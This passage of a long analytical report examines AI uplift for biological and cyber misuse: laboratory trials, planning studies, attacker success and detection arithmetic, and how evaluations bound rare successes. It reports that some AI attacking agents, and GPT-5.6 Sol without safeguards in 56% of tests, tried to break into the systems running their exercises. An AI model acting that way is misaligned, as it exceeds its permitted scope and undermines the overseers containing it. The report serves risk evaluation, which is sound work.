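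Including the work of joining steps in the risk chain partly answers this objection. Anterola and colleagues define the probability of each step on the condition that all the earlier ones have succeeded. If evaluators measure that probability with the same person and the actual results of the earlier steps, difficulties in passing work along will lower it. Tests that start every step with ideal materials will miss these difficulties. Evaluators can also count joining as a separate step. If it has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing the eight-step task with three tries at each step falls from 80% to 40%, which is still far above the original 6%.

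People can also do much of the work of combining partial help themselves. In an exercise on protecting crops, similar to the later one with Mythos 5.1, teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better overall than teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that these two-person teams did the equivalent of 40 to 95 working days of work in two days. In the later exercise, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team included a trained biologist, and the teams produced only written plans, which left the laboratory work untested.

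The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, where a model can sometimes join the steps without human help. When Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, it had to carry what it learned from one step to the next.

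## What have uplift studies found when AI help is partial or wrong?

Researchers can measure the value of imperfect help by giving a model to some people and not to others, and comparing their results. In the largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main task than novices with only the internet. AI has helped novices far more in tests done on a computer.

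### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

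Participants worked alone on five tasks. Three formed a core workflow that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The researchers set a goal for each task but provided no protocol, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

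Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that the models did any harm. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the results for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
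| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells. If the models had no effect, a gap at least that large in the AI group's favor would appear about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80% against 63%) and significant. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

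Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of DNA assembly. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, without helping many more of them finish.

The few people who finished may also have been unusually capable. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus, so the success rates for virus production already account for that step. If success at virus production were unrelated to success at DNA assembly, multiplying the two rates would give the share of people expected to complete the workflow, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group. The actual rates were two to three times as high, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at both, although nine finishers are too few to be sure.

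### What the trial can rule out

So few people finished that chance could easily have changed the main result. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%.

Suppose AI really raised the completion rate from 5% to 10%. A trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting this increase, would need roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

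The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference that the researchers hope to detect. Because the difference is squared, detecting a small one requires a very large trial. The Active Site trial had less than a fifth of this number of participants in each group.

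The trial's designers had expected a much larger effect, with about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group completing the workflow. Groups of 75 people would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a completion rate of about 12% in the AI group. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, or a rate of about 17%.

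Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more information from the same people, allowing for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that AI would make success 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind (95% range 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely on the core workflow (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance. But both analyses are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a doubling, and both make a fivefold increase very unlikely.

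The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists. A smaller effect, such as doubling the number of novices who could do the work, would still matter for the risk of a rare catastrophe, and the trial is only weak evidence against an effect of that size.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one without it, but a trial this small can establish little.

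On the first attempt, three of the five people in the AI group succeeded, compared with one of five in the other group. This large difference could be due to chance. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of those four would land in the AI group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four of five with AI and two of five without, although the written summary gives the second figure as three of five. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than novices would achieve without that help.

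Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to record in detail where people fail and how they use the model. Such records help identify which errors matter, but a developer deciding whether a model doubles a risk still needs an estimate of the size of the effect, which a study of ten people can't provide.

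### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on questions and programming tasks from eight difficult tests, with up to 13 hours allowed for some tasks. Ten participants from fields such as philosophy and political science alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each worked either with AI or without it. The models were from about the same period as those in the Active Site trial.

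Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. They also describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight tests, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests the experts also took. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while the experts scored 22%.

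Novices using AI often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%, either because they asked poor questions or because they did not trust good answers. About 83% of participants tried to verify what the models told them, but those who deferred more to the models tended to get better results, perhaps because novices rejected some correct answers when they checked them.

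The one test without a benefit was a long virology problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, which is not a meaningful difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models' usual advantage lay in finding the right source, and that giving everyone the paper removed it. (Some of the models also refused to help with this test, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.)

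Writing a protocol is closer to laboratory work than answering questions is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. AISI also tested selected protocols in a laboratory to confirm that the scores were meaningful.

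This is stronger evidence than a quiz score, because an incomplete protocol fails even if most of it is right. But a protocol is feasible if a skilled person could make it work. The Active Site trial, where the models improved the odds of success much less, suggests that many novices would still fail.

### Plans that experts judge

Other studies ask people to plan an attack and have experts judge the plans, because carrying them out would be unethical. Early studies of this kind found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two from 2024. RAND, an American research institute, compared 15 small teams, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50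 students and found at most a mild uplift, which was not significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. In a 2025 trial with eight to ten people in each group, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, they scored 1.70 times as high. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 stronger protections.

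A score of this kind measures the quality of a plan, not its chance of success, so Anthropic also counts critical failures, which are errors serious enough to make the whole attempt fail. For example, if a plan needed all ten of its parts to be correct, a novice who got four right alone and nine with a model would more than double their score, but both plans would fail. Anthropic reported a similar result in March 2025, when novices with Claude wrote somewhat better plans, but even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

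The same gap has appeared in trials with more capable people and newer models. PhD biologists scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In results published in April 2026, PhD biologists averaged 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.37 for those without a model. Reviewers did not consider even the best plans fully viable. The help could still be useful, because a team with months to work would have more time than trial participants to look for the remaining errors and correct them.

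Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study for Amazon to test an unnamed model before its release. The 527 participants had some scientific education but no completed degree in the relevant field. Some planned with the internet, some with the model, and some wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether the writers had used AI.

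The model counted as providing material uplift only if the improvement was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale for both new and revised plans. It met this standard for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer met the standard.

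Good instruction did not reliably produce better plans. Experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones, yet neither field showed material uplift. People used the model either to write a new plan or to revise an old one, and in at least one field its help made plans significantly better in one of these uses and significantly worse in the other.

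Amazon's framework is unusual because its test is explicitly whether a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, so Gupta and colleagues had to define "reliably". They compared the experts' estimates of each plan's chance of success with the share of past plots that had got equally far. For radiological weapons, only 3 of 42 past plots had led to the use of a weapon, so the threshold was 7%, and the plans' estimated chance of success averaged 23%. For biological weapons, the threshold was 26% and the plans averaged 7%.

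This method treats a plan that would fail three times out of four as reliable if earlier attackers failed even more often. That is a reasonable way to test whether a model makes things worse. But the radiological threshold is based on only three cases, and the method oddly requires more of a model in fields where past attackers were more successful.

### Were novices the right people to test?

Gupta and colleagues excluded experts because, they argue, experts can already plan an attack without a model, while safety frameworks focus mostly on whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. There are also far more novices than experts.

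Critics of this focus on novices reply that trained people will benefit first, because they can often do the laboratory work already and a model may fill the one gap that was stopping them. By the time a trial detects uplift for novices, the same models may have been helping specialists for a year or more. Past attackers also often had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefense researcher.

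Some evidence suggests that experts gain more from AI help. In OpenAI's 2024 study, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25 points, although neither increase was statistically significant. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed and says the size of the effect may depend on what users already know. It suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines.

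No one appears to have published a laboratory trial comparing experts with and without AI. An Active Site trial author, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains that such trials are harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and potentially dangerous results require closer supervision.

The threshold determines which group matters more. The Active Site participants were close to the people Anthropic has in mind for CB-1, though many had less training. Their results are relevant to that threshold but provide almost no evidence about the expert teams in CB-2. Evidence about those teams is becoming more important, because Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

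### Did the participants get enough out of the models?

Novices may also have underused the models. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although it is often easier to show a dish of cells or an unfamiliar machine in a photograph than to describe it. Some people hardly used the models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but it did not cover the laboratory tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement from a video than from a paragraph.

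If underuse was the main problem, people who used the models more should have done better. But they did not do significantly better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to examine, and neither did people who uploaded more pictures. In AISI's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither comparison is conclusive, because participants chose how much to use the models. Struggling participants may ask more questions, and so may keen ones who would have done well anyway.

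Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. This is presumably because the AI group had run into the models' limits and the internet group had not.

The trial also differed from real misuse in ways that could push the result in either direction. Participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks, and they lacked the tools that others build around a model after its release. The METR post concludes that it is not yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

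The models tested are now out of date. Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and no one appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026. According to the METR post, the trial cost $1.9 million, which is modest for a large AI company, and the greater obstacle is finding people who can run such studies. The post proposes a new trial about every six months instead of one for each model, because each trial would take longer than developers usually wait before a release.

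### Why a fivefold uplift meant only a doubled risk

The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core workflow. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because skills they use every day no longer seem difficult to them. (The groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.)

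The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median in this group fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%.

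Part of the explanation is probably that novices account for only some of the risk. The definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with how well novices follow a model's advice, and a government or a trained scientist could also cause an outbreak. Suppose a third of the original risk grows in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. A fivefold uplift then multiplies the total by 2/3 + 5/3, or about 2.3, which turns 0.3% into 0.7%. The same assumption predicts a risk of 1.2% if half of all participants succeeded, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are consistent with each other.

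Most of the forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly related to the ability to construct an influenza virus, and their forecasts of that ability changed more than their forecasts of an outbreak. They seem to have regarded skill as one of several barriers to an outbreak, another being that few people would want to cause one.

A doubling also matters when the harm is so large. Raising the annual chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people by 0.4 percentage points adds 400 expected deaths per year.

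### Which errors removed the benefit

DNA assembly is the clearest case in which wrong answers cancelled out the help. Participants needed the models to analyze genetic sequences and recommend specific pieces of DNA and chemicals, and the models often got these wrong. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at about the same rate.

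Participants still struggled despite having unlimited attempts and a good final check: they could send their assembled DNA for sequencing and get the result within a day. A result showing that the product is wrong may not show which earlier choice caused the problem. The models may also have repeated the same mistakes. AISI noticed a similar weakness in its own tests, where models could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

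Growing cells went better, and Hong and colleagues report that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it. Mistakes are also easier to learn from in this task, because a beginner can see whether the cells are multiplying and start another batch if they are not. Advice that is sometimes wrong can therefore still save someone several days.

The Los Alamos researchers saw a much less harmful kind of error. In an early version of their study, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Anyone standing in front of the machine could tell that the advice was wrong, but a wrong DNA sequence looks right to a novice, who may spend a week on it before discovering the mistake. How often a model is wrong may therefore matter less than how soon the user notices.

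Novices' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. Equally sure novices without AI were right about 35% of the time, so the models reduced overconfidence only slightly.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a model can be wrong most of the time and still help a great deal. On a test about human pathogens, the models averaged 41% on their own. Novices scored 10% without the models and 41% with them.

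The models were even less reliable on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Alone, they averaged 11%, and the best scored 21%. Novices who could question several models and compare their answers scored 28%. That figure is uncertain because a few participants had found some of the questions online, but people may sometimes be able to combine several unreliable sources to get more accurate answers than any one of them gives.

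## Which harms need one success, and which need consistent success?

A person who wants to start an epidemic has to release a working pathogen only once, because the disease then spreads on its own. A fraudster who steals $500 at a time needs 2,000 successes to make a million dollars. A spy who wants to stay hidden in a company's network for a year has to avoid serious mistakes the whole time. A model that fails nineteen times out of twenty might be useful for the epidemic or the fraud but would be hopeless for the spying.

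### One success, many successes or no mistakes

For a single-success harm such as the epidemic, what matters is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a cumulative harm such as fraud, what matters is the expected number of successes, kp. These two numbers are almost the same when success is unlikely overall. With p = 0.1% and 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.98% and the expected number of successes is 0.02.

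As successes become common, greater reliability increases cumulative harms much more than the chance of a single-success harm. With a 5% success rate, 100 attempts are already 99% likely to produce at least one success, so a more reliable model can hardly make a single-success harm more likely. But raising the success rate to 95% would increase the expected number of successes from 5 to 95. People also have time to react to cumulative harms. Banks can warn their customers and freeze accounts after the first few hundred frauds, whereas the first release of a pathogen may be a catastrophe.

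A cumulative harm doesn't necessarily need a reliable model. If a fraudster sends a million messages and one in a thousand works, there are 1,000 victims, and the 999,000 failures cost almost nothing. Consistency becomes essential when a mistake does the attacker serious harm or undoes earlier successes. If a spy has a 5% chance each week of making a mistake that ends the operation, the chance of lasting a year is 0.95^52, or about 7%. If the weekly chance of such a mistake is 0.1%, the chance of lasting a year is about 95%.

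Some operations fall between the fraud and the spying in how consistently they must succeed. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) tested a defense that rebuilds parts of a computer system and removes any software an intruder has installed. The simulated intruder was an AI agent using other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. It periodically checked whether its software was still running and broke in again if it wasn't. Each setback cost the attacker some income, and checking more often raised its risk of detection.

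### One intrusion into a critical system

A single intrusion can belong to either category. An intruder who shuts down one hospital's computers does serious but limited damage, and the total grows with the number of hospitals attacked. An intrusion into a software supplier can reach all of its customers at once. In 2017, hackers who had broken into the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program used the program's updates to spread NotPetya, malware that caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate.

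Breaking in is often only the first step of an attack. An intruder may need one lucky success to enter a power company's office network, then weeks of consistently careful work to reach the equipment that controls the power. In that case, a model's rate of successful break-ins is a poor guide to its chance of causing a blackout.

A model might fail many times before it finds a new software flaw and builds a working attack, but an ordinary program can then repeat that attack without the model. An unreliable model can therefore lead to consistently successful attacks, at least until the software's maker fixes the flaw. A test of how often the model succeeds would not measure how consistently the finished attack works.

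### The case for requiring consistency

The clearest argument for requiring consistency is OpenAI's claim that even occasional mistakes rule out large-scale cyber operations. Failures cost money, expose the attacker and keep an operation small.

Cost is the least convincing of these reasons. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network cost $168. If a model with the same cost per run succeeded only one time in twenty, each success would cost about $3,400 on average, which would not deter a criminal who expected a million-dollar ransom.

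Exposure matters more. Suppose that defenders detect and stop each failed attempt with probability d, and that the attacker keeps trying until they either succeed or get caught. Let S be the chance that success comes first. The attacker succeeds immediately with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker is back where they started. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

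S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success rate per attempt (p) | d = 0 | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |
| 95% | 100% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% |

If nobody is watching, an unreliable model only makes the attacker wait longer, because they can keep trying until they succeed. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 1 in 19 chance of leading defenders to stop the attacker, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 50%.

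Consistency matters even more to an attacker who wants many successes. If the attacker stops only when defenders catch a failure, the average number of successes before then is p / ((1 − p)d). With d = 10%, a model that succeeds 5% of the time produces about 0.5 successes, and one that succeeds 95% of the time produces 190. The second model is about three times as likely to succeed at least once, but it produces about 360 times as many successes on average. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would produce 990, so even an increase in the failure rate from 1% to 5% reduces the number of successes by about four-fifths. This is good support for OpenAI's remark about occasional mistakes.

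The calculation assumes that one detected failure ends the whole operation. That is reasonable for a single team attacking a well-monitored company, or a group of companies that quickly warn each other. It is much less reasonable for many separate attackers. If 20 of them each have the 10% chance in the table, at least one succeeds about 86% of the time.

It also fails for an attacker with many poorly defended targets. Someone who attacks 1,000 small companies with a 5% chance of success against each can expect 50 successful intrusions, even if the other 950 all notice and block the attempt. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that running many agents in parallel can make attacks profitable, and that agents "do not need to be expert hackers to be effective attackers".

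OpenAI's claim is therefore right about large operations that depend on secrecy, but wrong about those made up of separate, low-effort attempts. OpenAI may mostly have had secrecy in mind. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), which OpenAI published a few weeks after the claim, describes High models as able to develop new attacks on well-defended systems or to help with "complex, stealthy" intrusions. The argument for consistency fits stealthy intrusions well, but a single new attack on a well-defended system could be dangerous even if it took a hundred tries to develop.

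### How often do defenders notice?

Experiments on detection mostly measure how long it takes, which is not the same as the chance of stopping each failed attempt. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), AI agents imitated known hacking groups in 20 experiments. Defenders detected the agents after anything from eight minutes to more than two hours, and in three experiments they never did. In 8 of 10 experiments on one type of simulated company network, the agents worked through a management tool that the network already trusted, so network monitoring could not see their commands. (The tool's login details were already set up in the test, which may have made this easier than it would be in a real company.)

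Defenders who respond to an attack within eight minutes can still be too late. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four fairly weak models 100 times each against the same vulnerable system. Results and strategies varied widely between runs, but the first successful exploit consistently took about 30 seconds. Harder targets give defenders more time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the AI Security Institute's network took more than five hours and its median run took 15.4, so a security team that noticed the attack within two hours would have had a good chance of stopping it.

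Defenders have to contain an attack as well as notice it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) put AI defenders into simulated networks. One detected an attack after 32 minutes and contained it after 48. Another missed a problem with its monitoring but had already changed the network's passwords, which tripled the time the attacker needed. In one exercise, a defender detected the attack early but lost that advantage through its own mistakes, which included locking itself out. The researchers point out that human security teams make similar mistakes.

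Models also seem to have improved less at hiding than at attacking. Irregular, a security testing company, measures both. The table combines average success rates from Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and two other OpenAI system cards.

| Model | Attacking simulated networks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evading detection and defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
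| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Irregular changed its challenges and methods between some of these tests, so the table shows only a rough trend. Still, the evasion score stayed near 50% while the other two scores reached 100%. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex would be less useful in real operations where staying undetected is crucial.

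Few tests penalize a model for its mistakes. One exception is a simulated network that OpenAI used in early 2026, which temporarily locked the model out if it triggered too many defenses at once. All three models that OpenAI reported results for failed this test, although a model needed only one success in 16 tries to pass.

More recent results leave the question open. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the AI Security Institute's network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching. A successful run can include many failed steps, any of which might set off an alarm. If a run had 100 steps, each with a 2% chance of alerting defenders, only about 13% of runs would finish unnoticed. So a model that always succeeds on an unmonitored network could still fail most of the time when a security team is watching.

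### Practicing on a private copy

An attacker can often avoid exposure by practicing somewhere else. Anyone can install a widely used browser or database on their own computer and attack it there. The owner of the real target sees none of the failures, so d is zero during practice and the attacker spends only time and money. If the finished attack then has an 80% chance of working on the first attempt against the real target, the attacker is much more likely to succeed than someone who makes repeated p = 5% attempts directly on it. That person succeeds before being exposed 34% of the time if d = 10%, and 10% of the time if d = 50%.

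This is roughly how OpenAI tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. Practicing in private is much less useful when the attacker doesn't know what the target looks like. An outsider can't easily copy a company's internal network or the employees they might need to deceive.

The model's developer may detect failed attacks even if the target does not. OpenAI monitors its products for malicious cyber activity and considers repeated behavior when deciding how to respond. It could therefore notice a user's fifty failed attacks on a private copy of the target's system, but it would not see the same attacks by someone running an open-weight or stolen model on their own computers.

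Biological work is mostly private. A failed experiment in a closed room alerts nobody, although buying materials may attract attention. Even a failed attack can go unrecognized. In 1993 the cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbors complained about the smell, but the strain was almost harmless, and investigators did not identify the attack until years later, after the cult had killed people with nerve gas. The argument that attackers need consistent success is therefore weakest for biological attacks, where a single success would do the most harm.

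### A hundred serious attempts

Reliability still matters for harms that need only one success. In an invented example, 100 people seriously attempt to cause some harm. One would succeed without AI, three with an unreliable model and 30 with a reliable one. The unreliable model triples the number of successes, which would be alarming in any uplift study. But it adds only two successes, while the reliable model adds 29.

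The reliable model is much worse when harm is cumulative. When the first success causes most of the damage, whether it is much worse depends on how many people try. The next table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds if the same numbers are read as success rates of 1%, 3% and 30% for each independent attempt.

| Number of serious attempts | Without AI | Unreliable model | Reliable model |
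|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 97% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With 100 attempts, the unreliable model raises the chance of a catastrophe by 32 percentage points, and a reliable model would add only about five more. With one attempt, the reliable model is ten times as dangerous. Serious attempts at biological mass murder are rare, so the first two rows are probably more realistic for that threat. Reliability can therefore matter even when one success would be enough. An unreliable model can be dangerous enough to need strong safeguards and still be much less dangerous than a reliable one.

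### What failed attempts can do

Failed attempts can cause accidents, which a success rate doesn't measure. Suppose each failed experiment has a 1% chance of a serious accident that ends the project. The detection formula, with accidents in place of detection, gives a 16% chance of an accident before the first success at p = 5%, compared with 1% at p = 50%. If the experiment involves a pathogen that spreads, an accident could start the same epidemic as a deliberate release. For this kind of harm, a less reliable model could be more dangerous in one respect, because its users fail more often before they succeed.

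An AI agent that fails at its assigned attack may still damage something its user never meant to target. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, some attacking agents that could not get past the defenders began to attack the systems that ran the exercise. OpenAI tested for similar behavior by giving models very hard hacking tasks and watching whether they tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

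Other failures reduce harm. A model might wrongly tell an attacker that a workable plan is hopeless, or the attacker might test a good plan badly and give up. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) studies a related weakness in automated attacks on AI systems, where one model generates attempts and another judges which worked. Defenders can benefit from misleading the judge, because the attacker gains nothing from a false success.

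These effects can partly cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people make serious attempts and ten would succeed without AI. An unreliable model persuades four of those ten to abandon their plans but enables 24 other people to succeed. The total rises from ten to 30, or 3% of attempts, even though the model stopped 40% of the plans that would have worked. A trial that compares people with and without the model measures both effects, but a test of the model alone measures neither.

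Even a trial with people doesn't measure whether a model changes how many would try, because the researchers set the number of participants. A model that gives confident but mistaken advice may lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. If it drew 200 more people to join the original 100, and 1% of the newcomers succeeded, total successes would rise from three to five. A model known to fail might instead discourage people; some laboratory novices became less convinced over eight weeks that AI was helping them. There is little evidence about the size of either effect. In the invented example, though, the unreliable model would have to discourage two-thirds of the original 100 people to bring successes back down to one.

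## How should evaluations measure a capability that works only sometimes?

A model that fails a dangerous task ten times in a row could still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding on each attempt. Ruling out occasional success therefore takes far more runs than most evaluators do. An average score also leaves out much of what a developer needs to know.

### What failed runs cannot show

If the success rate per attempt is p, then n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find how high p could plausibly be after n failures, evaluators look for the rate at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

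(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 10 of its runs, the upper limit on its success rate is 26% at 95% confidence. For larger numbers of runs, n, the limit is close to 3/n, so after 100 failures in a row the rate could still be about 3%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, and a model that fails ten times may well have no chance of succeeding.

Whether a 3% limit is reassuring depends on how many attempts a real user could make. The next table shows a user's chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were at the limit.

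| Runs, all failed | Upper limit on success rate | User's chance with 20 attempts | User's chance with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% | 26% |

An evaluator who sees 100 failures in 100 runs can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that a user with 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true for any number of attempts, as long as the evaluator and the user make the same number. To be 95% confident that the user's chance is below 10%, the evaluator needs about 28 failed runs, with no successes, for every attempt the user could make. For a user with 20 attempts, that is 569 runs. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network, those runs would cost about $96,000 for a single task, while the user's 20 attempts would cost about $3,400.

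Evaluators can study very rare successes with fewer runs by dividing a long task into stages. Suppose a task has four stages, and a model that reaches a stage completes it 20% of the time. The whole task then succeeds once in 625 runs on average, and evaluators would need about 1,900 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If they can save the model's progress after each stage and start new runs from there, 50 runs per stage would produce about ten successes at each. Multiplying the four rates would probably estimate the overall rate to within a factor of three. The new runs have to start from the model's own earlier work, not from ideal starting points.

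### What a useful report contains

The next table shows what evaluators could report about a model, using an invented example with three tasks and 100 runs of each.

| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Successes on each task | Task A: 5 of 100. Task B: 0 of 100. Task C: 98 of 100 |
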